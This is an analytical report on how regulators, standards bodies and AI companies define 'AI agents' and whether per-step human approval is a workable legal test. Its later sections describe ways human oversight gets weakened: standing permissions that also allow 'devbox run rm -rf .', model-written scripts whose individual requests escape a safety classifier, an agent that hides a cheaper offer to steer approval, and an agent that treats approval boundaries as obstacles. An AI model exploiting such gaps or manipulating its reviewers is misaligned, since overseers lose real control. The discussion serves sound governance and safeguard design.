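*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), February guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), starts from a much shorter definition, in which an AI agent is any AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". This is too broad on its own, since a chatbot that drafts an email arguably does that. The guidance narrows the definition by describing two distinctive features of agents: they use the language model to break a task into smaller ones, and they call on other services to carry those out. Requiring a language model also excludes the stock program and any AI system that acts by another technique.

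The AEPD then lists six general characteristics that an agent may have "to a greater or lesser degree": autonomy, perception of the environment, action, proactivity, planning and reasoning, and memory with adaptability. It describes autonomy as "being able to operate without constant human intervention". An assistant that stops before every command seems to need constant intervention, so someone who read only this description might conclude that it is not an agent.

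The AEPD later rules this out in the guidance by listing four levels of autonomy and calling the system an agent at all of them. At the lowest level, "the agent proposes, the human operates". At the second, the two collaborate. At the third, the agent operates but consults a person or seeks approval, and at the fourth, it operates while the person observes. The organisation responsible for the personal data chooses the level. The coding assistant could sit at the first or third level, depending on whether "operating" means approving a command or running it.

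The AEPD also gives the label little legal weight. Its example is an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and transport, makes the purchases and sends the employee the plans. The basic data protection questions, such as what the data is for and whether the organisation needs all of it, would be the same if an office assistant or an outside travel agency made the arrangements. The AEPD recommends starting with that comparison and then looking at what the agent adds. Automation can raise further questions, including whether the agent makes automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which the organisation has to answer by looking at what the agent does in its particular process.

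Singapore's framework says that agents usually have "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a goal set by the user. The version that IMDA published on 20 May 2026 breaks this down into two properties. An agent's "action-space" is the range of things it can do, which depends on its software and permissions. Its "autonomy" is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and the level of human involvement. So IMDA, like the ICO, treats instruction and review separately. A detailed procedure and a requirement for approval each reduce autonomy, and an agent can have one without the other.

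These two properties describe the coding assistant better than the label "tool" or "agent" does. With the prompts on, the assistant has a wide action-space and little autonomy. When the user turns the prompts off, its autonomy increases but its action-space stays the same.

IMDA also includes human approvals in its diagram of a simple agent's core components, alongside the model, its memory and its instructions, so it treats approval as part of the agent. This makes sense for a document meant to recommend safeguards, one of which is to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. If enough approval turned an agent into something else, an organisation that required that much approval would fall outside the framework, and the framework's other recommendations on testing, permissions and monitoring would no longer apply.

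The agreement between Spain and Singapore is weaker evidence than it looks. IMDA's four levels of human involvement are nearly the same as the AEPD's, and both bodies cite *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025). They may well have adopted the paper's approach without separately considering whether a fully reviewed system should count as an agent.

Neither Singapore's framework nor the AEPD's guidance creates new law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The AEPD's guidance explains how to comply with the GDPR, which is binding, but the guidance's definition of an agent does not determine who must comply with the GDPR.

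### The definitions side by side

| Source | Legal force | What makes a system an agent | Role of human review | Coding assistant that asks before every command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Binding | No definition of an agent; an AI system infers how to generate outputs and has some autonomy | Not mentioned | An AI system, with no separate category for agents |
| European Commission, FAQ | Not binding | Takes in input and executes actions that may affect its environment | Not mentioned | Agent |
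| EDPS | Forecast, not binding | AI agent: one system that performs tasks and uses other software. Agentic AI: coordinates several agents towards larger goals | Close oversight may count against "agentic AI" | AI agent, but not agentic AI |
| ICO | Early thinking, expressly not guidance | Generative AI with access to other software that can plan, act and adapt | Lowers autonomy, which is a matter of degree | Agent |
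| AEPD | Guidance on a binding law | Uses language models to meet a goal, with some autonomy, planning and action | Sets the level of autonomy | Agent |
| IMDA | Voluntary | Some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps | Sets the level of autonomy | Agent |

Five of these six texts describe what an agent is, and none of the five uses human review of each step as the threshold. All five include the ability to act on the outside world or use other software. All except the Commission's also mention planning and some form of independence, though the EDPS mentions planning only for agentic AI. Some older laws written for other purposes, such as E-SIGN's rules on electronic contracts, do define a system by the absence of human review.

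The count is less decisive than it seems, because "independence" can still be read as requiring freedom from step-by-step approval. Two law firms describing EU law differ on this point, and both accept that the AI Act does not define an agent. Steptoe lists, as one defining characteristic of agents, that they carry out intermediate steps "without requiring human approval at every step". On a literal reading, an assistant that needs approval for every command is therefore not an agent. Bristows writes that an agent's autonomy "ranges from requiring confirmation for each action to full end-to-end execution", which makes the same assistant an agent.

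Nannini and colleagues use close counterparts of both phrases in a single sentence. They list the autonomous execution of intermediate steps, without approval for each one, as a characteristic of agents, then say that the degree of autonomy ranges from confirmation of every action to full autonomy. The two halves conflict, because an agent at the low end of that range executes nothing without approval. Nannini and colleagues probably mean that agents are able to work without approval and that people decide how much approval to require. Steptoe's wording corresponds to the first half of the sentence and Bristows's to the second.

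Even Steptoe's version might not exclude the products people use. Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, allows some actions without asking for approval. Only an assistant that needed permission for every step, even reading a file, would clearly fall outside the definition.

These definitions of an agent have caused little harm so far because no legal duty depends on them. A legislature looking for a ready-made definition could easily adopt the AEPD's "without constant human intervention" and omit the four levels that explain it. A company whose product requires human approval before every command could then plausibly argue that the statute did not apply to it.

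## How do standards bodies and companies define an AI agent?

A legislature looking for an existing definition could also turn to technical standards or to the companies that build agents. Neither uses human review to distinguish an agent from a tool. The rules of some online shops and a payment protocol do include review, but mostly as a condition on the purchase. Software that meets the condition is still an agent under those rules.

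### Standards

The main international vocabulary for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, from a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, quotes its definition of an AI agent as something automated that reacts to what it senses around it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". The standard came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and a Norwegian catalogue entry, ISO (2022), still lists the first edition.

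The coding assistant fits this definition with its approval prompts on or off. The stock program is harder to classify. It senses the number of boxes and orders more, but it has goals of its own only if a threshold that a programmer set counts as one. If it does, a thermostat also nearly qualifies as an agent, and only the word "AI" in the definition excludes it. oneM2M seems to have found the definition insufficient for current products, because it goes on to describe agentic AI as using large general-purpose models to break complex problems into steps.

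The American government's description is narrower. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which describes agent systems as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions" that affect real systems or environments. Under this description, an agent system contains at least one generative model, plus software that lets the model take "a range of discretionary actions". The stock program doesn't qualify, because it has no generative model and no discretion. NIST also limits the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes the email chatbot and arguably a research assistant that only reads and summarises web pages.

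NIST's description may cover a system whose actions a person approves first, although a company might argue that such actions are not "autonomous". NIST describes what the systems are capable of and says that they "can" run with little or no human oversight, which implies that they can also run with a lot. It also asks respondents about "approvals for consequential actions", which it lists alongside limits on network access as a security measure for agents. Singapore's framework similarly treats approval as a safeguard within an agent. However, approving consequential actions does not mean approving every step, so NIST may not have had a fully reviewed system in mind.

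Descriptions of agents can change when they are summarised. A week after NIST's request appeared, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards in the United States, published a notice about it. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals "without constant human intervention". That phrase is not in NIST's request, and it is nearly identical to the Spanish regulator's description of autonomy. ANSI probably didn't intend to change the meaning, since this has become a stock way to describe agents. But someone who read only the summary could conclude that NIST excludes a closely supervised assistant. A condition about human review could get into a standard or a statute this way without anyone having argued for it.

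In February, NIST started a programme to develop agent standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" and mentions agents that work for hours, debug code, manage email and shop, but gives no fuller definition. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the planned work: voluntary guidelines to support standards written by industry, open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. The identity research may matter more than a definition, because a shop that wants to know whether a person approved a purchase must first know which software it is dealing with and whom that software acts for.

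*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also suggested that the government offer implementation guidance and promote standards.

### What developers mean by the word

Developers disagree with each other too. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed ways of evaluating agents and found no standard definition. They point out that "agent" may mean a system that calls outside software, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time, although these need different kinds of testing. They also cite a study of users by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they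 didn't know how much it would do.

OpenAI's definition of agents, as Lassiter and Bent quote it, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "Independently" could mean without approval or without detailed instructions. If it means without approval, a coding assistant that asks before each command is not an agent. OpenAI does not seem to define agents that strictly, since its Codex documentation discusses "agent approvals" and explains how to make the program stop and ask.

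Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and its use of other software to complete a task, rather than following "a fixed script". Anthropic has also defined an agent more loosely, as an AI system equipped to take actions. Neither definition depends on human review.

Anthropic's stricter definition and the per-step test can classify the same program differently. Suppose a company writes a program that passes each invoice to a language model, asks whether it looks genuine, and pays it if the answer is yes. Nobody reviews the payments, so the program is an agent under the per-step test. It isn't one under Anthropic's stricter definition, because the programmer fixed the sequence and the model only answers a question. The coding assistant with its prompts on is an agent under that definition, because the model decides what to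 try next, but it is a tool under the per-step test.

The invoice program may well be the more dangerous of the two, since a fraudster only has to write an invoice that fools the model. Anthropic's definition describes well how the software works, but it would be a poor guide to where a company needs a human check.

Anthropic describes an agent as having four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and limits, the software the model can use, and the environment it runs in. This doesn't quite match its own definition, in which the agent is the model. In the four-component description, a requirement for human approval is part of the harness, and so part of the agent. An example is a rule that Claude must never submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation.

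In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads the photos, sorts the expenses and enters them in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, Claude might pause and ask whether to look up the expenses policy. That pause would not satisfy a test requiring human review of each step, because Claude decides when to ask, and the user cannot refuse a step that Claude never raises. A rule that makes the software stop for confirmation every time would satisfy the test.

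Anthropic also lets users choose, for each kind of action, whether to allow it always, require approval or block it. Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. If the per-step test applies to the whole system, one unreviewed look at the calendar makes Claude an agent, even though a person approves everything that other people will notice. If the test applies to each action separately, Claude is an agent when it reads the calendar and a tool when it sends the invitation, which is a strange way to classify a product, though a reasonable way to set permissions.

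### Amazon's broad definition

Definitions in a platform's terms have more immediate consequences because they bind anyone who uses the platform. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an "Agent" as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on behalf of a person or organisation, or on their instructions. The definition doesn't require AI, goals or planning, so the stock program is an agent if it orders its paper from Amazon. "Semi-autonomous" also seems to cover an assistant that fills a basket and then waits for its user to confirm the order. The version dated August 2026 still contained rules for agents, according to *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

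Under these rules, an agent must identify itself in every web request and answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It may not imitate the speed of human typing or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. Amazon can restrict or prohibit an agent's access. The rules apply even if the customer approves every order.

Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced similar rules for businesses that sell through its site. The requirements for "automated software or AI agents" include identifying themselves and stopping when Amazon asks. Sellers replied with questions about ordinary programs. One seller used software to collect new orders and send back tracking numbers. Another used an outside service to claim reimbursements from Amazon and asked whether that service was now an agent. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up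 sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026), in the advertising trade press, reported that the announcement set no threshold of automation and that the question about reimbursements had received no official answer in the thread.

PPC Land also connects the rules to Amazon's commercial interests. Amazon has its own agents for sellers and advertisers, and its advertising business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop. Amazon complained that such agents burden its advertising systems, which have to filter out visits by software. This filtering is needed even if a person confirms the order, because the software has already loaded the pages. That may explain why Amazon's definition doesn't depend on human review and covers almost any automated visitor that Amazon might want to turn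 away.

### Shops that want a final check

In July 2025 Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, added a warning to its merchants' robots.txt files, which give instructions to automated visitors. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) quoted the warning, which forbids "buy-for-me" agents and any "end-to-end flow" that completes payment "without a final review step". Ilya Grigorik of Shopify said the change neither added nor removed any rules for bots or agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents*.

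eBay's ban on order flows "without human review" came half a year later and is so similar that eBay may have borrowed the wording. Value Added Resource notes that eBay had already put limits on agents in its own robots.txt file in December. The user agreement is stricter than Shopify's line in two ways: it specifies that the review must be human, and it covers attempts to place an order as well as completed payments.

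Shopify's line requires one review, at the end. An assistant that searches listings, chooses a product, fills the basket and picks a delivery date by itself complies if the customer checks the order before paying. Under the per-step test, the same assistant would be an agent because nobody reviewed the earlier steps.

Shopify has since built the final check into its services for developers. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, an agent can search for products and build a cart. A buyer who has not signed in with Shop, Shopify's account for shoppers, then reviews the order and pays on the merchant's page. If the buyer has signed in, the agent can complete the checkout after the buyer confirms the total and selects a payment method. Developers who use the underlying protocol directly instead of Shopify's hosted service need Shopify's permission before their agents can complete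 a checkout.

*Agent Instructions*, a file that the Shopify shop Standards Manual publishes for visiting agents, states the rule most bluntly: "Checkout requires human approval." The next sentence forbids agents to complete payment "without explicit buyer consent", a slightly different condition. A customer who approved the purchasing assistant's plan in the morning has arguably given explicit consent, even if no human approves the checkout that afternoon. The file also says that the buyer "must approve payment", which favours the stricter reading. An express reference to the time of the purchase, like the one in E-SIGN, would settle the question.

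### Paying when nobody is there

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical specification from Google, has the most detailed rules on this point. More than sixty firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Existing payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust, which doesn't hold when an agent starts a payment by itself.

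AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two modes. In "human present" mode, the user sees the final order and approves the order and its payment. In "human not present" mode, the user approves limits in advance, and the agent makes a purchase within them.

Both modes rely on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate gives the companies handling the money evidence that the agent may make the payment. A mandate is "closed" if it covers one exact order and "open" if it sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

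With the human present, a purchase runs as follows in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user asks the agent to shop. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed record of the order.
2. The agent prepares the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that has to run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model involved.
3. The screen shows the user the details, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates if the user agrees.
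4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a token that the agent can use to pay.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket and starts the payment. Its payment processor then checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same order.
6. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The separate screen is better than an approval prompt that relies on the agent's description. AP2 treats the agent as "a potential attacker", and the shop's signature on the order makes it hard for the agent to show the user one purchase and make another.

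*Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which the payments company Worldline wrote for an earlier version of the protocol, gives an example of the other mode. A customer wants a pair of limited-edition trainers as soon as a shop releases them next Tuesday, if they cost less than €250. Under the current version, the customer uses the trusted screen to approve open mandates with these limits and then leaves. On Tuesday the agent fills the basket and signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. It sends them with the open mandates, which name that key so that no other software can use them.

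The shop then checks that the order fits the customer's limits, and the company that holds the payment details does the same for the payment. If the trainers cost €260, the purchase fails. Ordinary code has to perform these checks, even if the shop uses a language model for everything else. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, which is meant to stop it from using one permission to buy several things. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. If a limit is unresolved, the shop can also return an error and bring the customer back to approve the exact order, which turns the purchase into a human-present one.

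This is close to the per-step test, but AP2 applies it only to purchases. Nobody has to approve the searches or the choice of shop in either mode. The customer's presence determines who signs the final mandates and what the other companies must check, but not whether the software is an agent. AP2 calls a participant "agentic" if a language model handles its communications, so it expects the shopping software to be agentic whether or not the customer is present. A shop can also be agentic, but the stock program can't.

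AP2 also accepts the absence of a human. It replaces approval of the order with limits that other companies enforce, much as the rules on algorithmic trading do. According to the specification, a purchase with a human present could often go through a traditional online checkout instead. AP2 is therefore mainly useful for purchases that no person approves individually.

In a "human present" purchase, the signature may come from a credential that belongs to the user, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key if the shop trusts that company. The shop then relies on the provider's claim that a person approved the order. Neither kind of signature proves that the person read the screen, but both create a record that the parties can use in a dispute. PayPal says accountability under AP2 rests with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent.

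### Why the lines differ

| Source | Force | What makes a system an agent | Role of human review | Assistant whose user approves every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Voluntary standard | Senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals | Not mentioned in the definition | Agent |
| NIST, request for information | Not binding | A generative model with software that lets it plan and take autonomous actions | A security measure | Agent |
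| OpenAI | Company's description | Accomplishes tasks independently for a user | Unclear from the wording | Agent in OpenAI's own usage |
| Anthropic | Company's description | A model that directs its own processes | A setting for each kind of action | Agent |
| Amazon, customer terms | Contract | Any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone | Not mentioned | Agent |
| eBay, user agreement | Contract | No definition | Its absence appears in one example of banned access | May still need eBay's permission |
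| Shopify, developer rules | Condition of access | No definition | Buyer confirms the total or pays on the shop's page | Agent, and may complete a purchase on some routes |
| AP2 | Technical protocol | A language model handles its communications | Determines who signs and what others check | Agent, in human-present mode |

A company generally benefits from calling its AI product an agent, because the word suggests that the product can do more than chat. It has little reason to adopt a definition under which the product stops being an agent whenever a customer turns on approval prompts, unless the label starts to bring expensive duties.

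A platform sees only the requests that reach its servers, so Amazon can't tell whether a person reads the basket before the assistant submits it. If its rule depended on human review, Amazon would have to rely on the assistant's report that the review took place. A rule for all automated software is easier to enforce and gives the platform more control over its competitors. eBay mentions human review but doesn't require proof of it, which makes enforcement harder. Shopify partly avoids the problem by sending some buyers to the merchant's own page, where they have to act for themselves, and AP2 requires a signature.

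An employer is in a better position to find out what reviewers do. It can tell its staff to read everything an AI system produces before it leaves the office, give them time to do so and check whether they have. This rule would work for both an email chatbot and a coding assistant, and the employer would not have to decide whether either is an agent. But the rule covers only what leaves the office. A coding assistant might delete a shared folder while producing a good report, and an employee who reads the report carefully may never notice. To prevent that, the employer would have to restrict which folders the assistant can change or require approval before it deletes anything.

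## Is "a human reviews every action" a clear enough test?

Official definitions and company policies mostly don't use human review as the threshold for an agent, but the per-step test has some advantages over definitions that rely on words like "planning" and "independence". Most of its difficulties come from uncertainty about what "reviews", "every" and "action" cover, and a careful drafter could deal with several of them.

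### The case for the test

Suppose a coding assistant proposes to delete a folder. If it has to wait for approval, someone can still save the folder. Otherwise, the folder may be gone before anyone knows it was at risk. The per-step test depends on who makes the last decision before an action happens. Review also means that someone can explain why the deletion was approved. Whether the assistant made a plan first matters much less to the folder's owner.

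The test is also fairly easy to check. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated ten applications by reading their source code, without running them. All ten were built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which each agent has a setting for human input. With "always", the agent asks a person after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for human input. Three researchers agreed fairly well on how far each application involved people, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on what actions the applications could take was lower, at 0.30.

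Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user, one did so only about when to stop, and two always did. The per-step test would apparently classify those two as tools and the other eight as agents. But one of the two, GraphRAG_Ollama, runs several sub-agents, and the only one that consults the user is not among those that carry out the work. Cihon and colleagues warn that a system can keep a human in the loop while complex and opaque activity goes on elsewhere in it. An inspector therefore has to find out which steps the user reviews.

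Settings files can also be easy to read. In the configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex, one line identifies who reviews approval requests (in this case, another AI system) and another lists the sandbox modes that Codex may use. Anthropic's documentation describes a log that an organisation can have Claude Code export, with an entry for every permission decision. Each entry records whether a person answered a prompt or the program decided from its settings. The log also records changes of permission mode. An auditor could use it to estimate what share of last week's commands a person had approved.

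A law based on the test would also give companies a reason to keep people involved, because a product under per-step review would avoid any duties the law placed on agents. Some customers already want human involvement. When Thomson Reuters promised human oversight of its new AI products for lawyers, the legal news site Above the Law joked that this was less cool for a technology conference but "a lot more heartwarming to a malpractice carrier", meaning an insurer that pays for lawyers' mistakes. Anthropic makes auto mode the default in Claude Code, except for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual mode unless they choose otherwise. How much human review helps depends on whether the people who approve steps check them.

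### The same software on both sides of the line

The test is easy to check by looking at the software's settings, but the result can change when those settings do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers at first had to enable auto mode with a command before they could select it. The default later changed, which put the same software in the other category.

The category can change even when nobody changes a setting. If the classifier in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. The program thus goes from agent to tool for one command and back, perhaps within a minute. Whether Claude Code is a tool or an agent therefore depends on the deployment, meaning a particular copy of the program with particular settings, and the answer holds only while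 those settings last.

A defender of the test can accept this. MiFID II regulates algorithmic trading as an activity, so a firm that does it has extra duties even if some of its staff still trade by hand. A law could similarly put duties on any organisation that lets an AI system act without review, however the system is marketed. This works well for deployers, who can check their own settings.

The test works less well for providers, who design a product before they know how anyone will configure it. But providers choose whether approval prompts are on by default and whether a customer can lock that setting. An employer can be confident that its assistant will remain a tool if it has locked the prompts on, but not if any employee can turn them off with a key press.

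An administrator who wants to lock the approval prompts has to do more than disable auto mode. One press of Shift+Tab still switches the user from Manual mode to acceptEdits, which lets Claude Code edit, move and delete most files in its working folder without asking.

### What counts as one step?

One approval can cover a lot of activity. Anthropic's documentation shows an approval prompt for the command "npm test", described as "Run the test suite". The command runs whatever script the project's developers have stored under that name, and that script might carry out hundreds of operations, write files and contact a server.

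A model can also write its own script, with loops and conditions, that makes many requests in one run. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains how (the title uses "tool" in the developers' sense). Claude Code has a similar option, Code Mode. When Code Mode and auto mode are both on, the classifier checks the model's code once before it runs, but not the separate requests the code makes.

Steps can also be too small. Cihon and colleagues ask whether a system that needs approval after each mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. They think the answer might depend on which kinds of action need approval. Ordering printer paper through a website could take thirty clicks. Someone who approves them one at a time has reviewed every step, but learns very little about what the office is buying from a request to click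 on a certain part of the screen. The test also gives every step the same weight, whether it is reading the stockroom list or paying a supplier €10,000.

Philosophers have a similar difficulty counting human actions. In Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson wrote that "I do not do four things, but only one", and that the one act has four descriptions. G. E. M. Anscombe had argued similarly in the 1950s, using the example of a man who, by moving his arm up and down, works a pump and poisons the people who drink the water. Alvin Goldman later held that each description picks out a separate action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the question as open.

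Even if philosophers agreed on how to count actions, it wouldn't help a legislature much. If Davidson is right, a person has performed one action however far its effects spread, so the number of actions doesn't show how much there is to review. If Goldman is right, there are as many actions as there are descriptions of what the person did, and nobody could review them all. Either way, someone has to stipulate how large a step is, much as a statute defines a working day.

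Anscombe also held that people act intentionally under some descriptions and not under others. The man in Davidson's example meant to turn on the light but not to alert anybody. Similarly, a user who allows "Run the test suite" has agreed to the command under that description. If the script also uploads a list of customers, the user has approved the command without considering an upload. Whoever writes the description therefore influences what the person reviews, and in Claude Code the model writes it.

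The most sensible way to decide what counts as one step is by its effects. A person could be required to approve any action that changes something outside the system's own workspace, sends information to someone or commits anyone to pay. Some software already works roughly like this. OpenAI advises developers to keep writes and other sensitive actions out of model-written programs by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". For some kinds of service, an approval policy can also pause a running program at a specific request until a person allows it, so a loop with 300 harmless requests and one payment stops only for the payment. Bristows similarly recommends controlling individual actions, with more checking for those that are riskier or harder to reverse.

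Even the difference between reading and changing takes work to define. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, such as listing a folder or searching a file. One of them, "find", can also delete files, so Claude Code asks when the command includes that option. On Windows it also asks before reading from a network location, because doing so can send the user's login details to the remote machine. A statute could hardly include every such rule, but it could list the effects that matter and leave the details to a technical standard. The test would then require review only of consequential actions, and people will disagree about which those are.

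### Standing permissions and AI reviewers

When Claude Code asks for approval to run "npm test", the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" as well as yes or no. Claude Code then saves a rule that allows commands starting with "npm test" in future sessions on the same project. If the user creates this rule on Monday and the assistant runs the tests forty times on Thursday, a person has made one decision about forty steps, and the tests may have changed in between.

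A rule can also allow more than its author realises. For example, "devbox run" is a command that starts other programs, so a rule that allows anything beginning with those words also allows "devbox run rm -rf .", an instruction to delete everything in the current folder. Teams can share permission rules with all their developers, so a command may run without a prompt on one person's machine because a colleague decided it was safe.

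In other cases the reviewer isn't human. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second Codex agent decides on requests that would otherwise wait for the user. When the main agent wants to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as reach a blocked website, the reviewing agent receives a shortened record of the session and the exact request, then returns a decision with reasons. If it refuses, the main agent must find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Routine actions inside the sandbox get no review. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which fairly describes what the main agent can do. But the per-step test requires a human reviewer, so the second agent's approval doesn't satisfy it.

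The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewing agent. The agent can refuse again if the policy does not allow users to override that kind of refusal. The AI reviewer can therefore block a step that a person wants to approve.

A drafter could settle most of these cases in a few words. Requiring review by a person would exclude AI reviewers, and requiring that review "at the time of the action", in E-SIGN's phrase, would exclude standing permissions. But Codex would then be an agent with or without an AI reviewer, so a company would gain no legal advantage by using the reviewer, which is the safer choice.

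There are good reasons to want an AI reviewer. OpenAI says it separated the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer also doesn't get bored. But OpenAI says the reviewer can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to fool it, and Anthropic says auto mode should not replace review of sensitive operations. A law could require AI review as a safeguard for agents without counting it as human review.

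It can also be hard to prove that a person made a decision. In Claude Code's log, the entry "config" means that the program decided without a prompt. The reason could be a standing permission, the current mode, a company policy or that the action is always safe, and Anthropic says that the entry does not show which. The entry at least does not credit a person with the program's decision. But in programs that other developers build on Claude Code with Anthropic's development kit, the log attributes later steps under a standing permission to the user, just like the original approval, so an auditor could count forty human decisions when the user made only one.

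A user may press a key that approves an action without having decided to approve it. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when they answer an approval prompt. In versions before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and lost the comment.

### Refusing is not the same as choosing

Suppose the office has run out of paper, and the purchasing assistant asks for approval to buy twenty boxes at €60 each. Another shop sells the same paper for €35 a box, but the assistant doesn't show that offer. The person will probably accept, since refusing leaves the office without paper. If they do, the office pays €500 more than it needed to, even though a person made the final decision.

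A reviewer who can only accept or refuse a proposal will generally accept anything better than refusing, even if much better options exist, so whoever selects the proposal has most of the influence over the result. This weakens the argument that the test identifies who is in control. Karnofsky's version of a tool would have avoided some of this problem by displaying alternatives.

The power to refuse still matters, just as a manager's approval of a purchase matters even when someone else selected it. A reviewer can also explain a refusal. In Claude Code, if a user adds a comment to a "no", the model receives it and continues the task with that guidance. A few such refusals can steer the work quite precisely. A comment on a "yes" is less useful for that step, because the model receives it only after the program has carried out the action.

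Plan approval can give the user more say than per-step review does. Before Claude Code begins, the user can request changes to the plan or rewrite it in a text editor. Someone who rewrites a plan and then lets the assistant work unwatched has probably shaped the result more than someone who accepts fifty commands in a row, yet only the second person's assistant is a tool under the per-step test. A drafter could require the system to present alternatives, as in the ICO's example of an assistant that asks its user to pick from recommended purchases. That would help with purchases, but for most commands in a coding session it would waste time, and the assistant would still choose which alternatives to show.

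### Is the loop a better line?

Osmond and Jego think regulators are wrong to distinguish systems by how much people are involved. They criticise the AI Act and NIST for treating autonomy as a matter of "levels". In their view, a system becomes agentic when a developer puts a model in a loop like the one in Codex. An email chatbot has no such loop, and watching it less closely wouldn't give it one. They call this a difference in kind, "not a difference in degree of human absence".

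Checking for the loop is a good test because the loop remains when a user turns on approval prompts, and an inspector can find it in the code. The loop also explains why the coding assistant seems so different from the email chatbot even when a person approves every command. After each approval, the assistant gets the result and uses it to decide what to propose next.

However, in the same section, Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the surrounding software acting on it. That is very close to the per-step test. Their introduction also describes agentic systems as acting "without human confirmation at each step".

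Both claims can be true if agency and autonomy are separate properties. Agency would then depend on the loop and autonomy on the absence of human confirmation, so a system could have either, both or neither. The program that uses a model to check whether each invoice looks genuine, and pays it if so, would have autonomy without agency.

| | A person confirms each step | Nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|
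| The model works in a loop | Coding assistant, approval on | Coding assistant, approval off |
| No loop | Email chatbot | Invoice program |

Using both properties classifies these systems better than using either alone. A rule based only on the loop would miss the invoice program, which can lose a lot of money. A rule based only on confirmation would put the chatbot and the supervised coding assistant in the same category, even though the assistant can delete files if its user makes one careless decision.

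Osmond and Jego don't keep autonomy and agency separate. Elsewhere they say that "agentic autonomy" is the shift to a loop, which treats the two as the same thing. Their proposed definition of an agentic system also requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". A coding assistant whose user approves two hundred commands fails that condition, even though it has the loop they think makes a system agentic. They complain that reserving the term for the most autonomous systems creates a safe harbour for less autonomous ones that already run in a loop, but their definition gives the same safe harbour to any company that adds approval prompts. They could fix this by deleting the words about human intervention.

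They also seem to go too far in denying that autonomy has degrees. A system that takes hundreds of steps can wait for a person at all of them, at none, or only before payments, and it makes sense to call it more autonomous the less often it waits, even though at any single step it either waits or doesn't. Their own definition also uses the word "minimal", which is a matter of degree.

### Which reading survives

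The design reading gives the most stable results. It is close to UNCITRAL's idea of review that a system needs in order to act. But it classifies almost any assistant that can run commands as an agent, even while a person approves every command. A legislature that chose this reading would mostly be defining agents by their ability to act, and human review would make very little difference to the classification.

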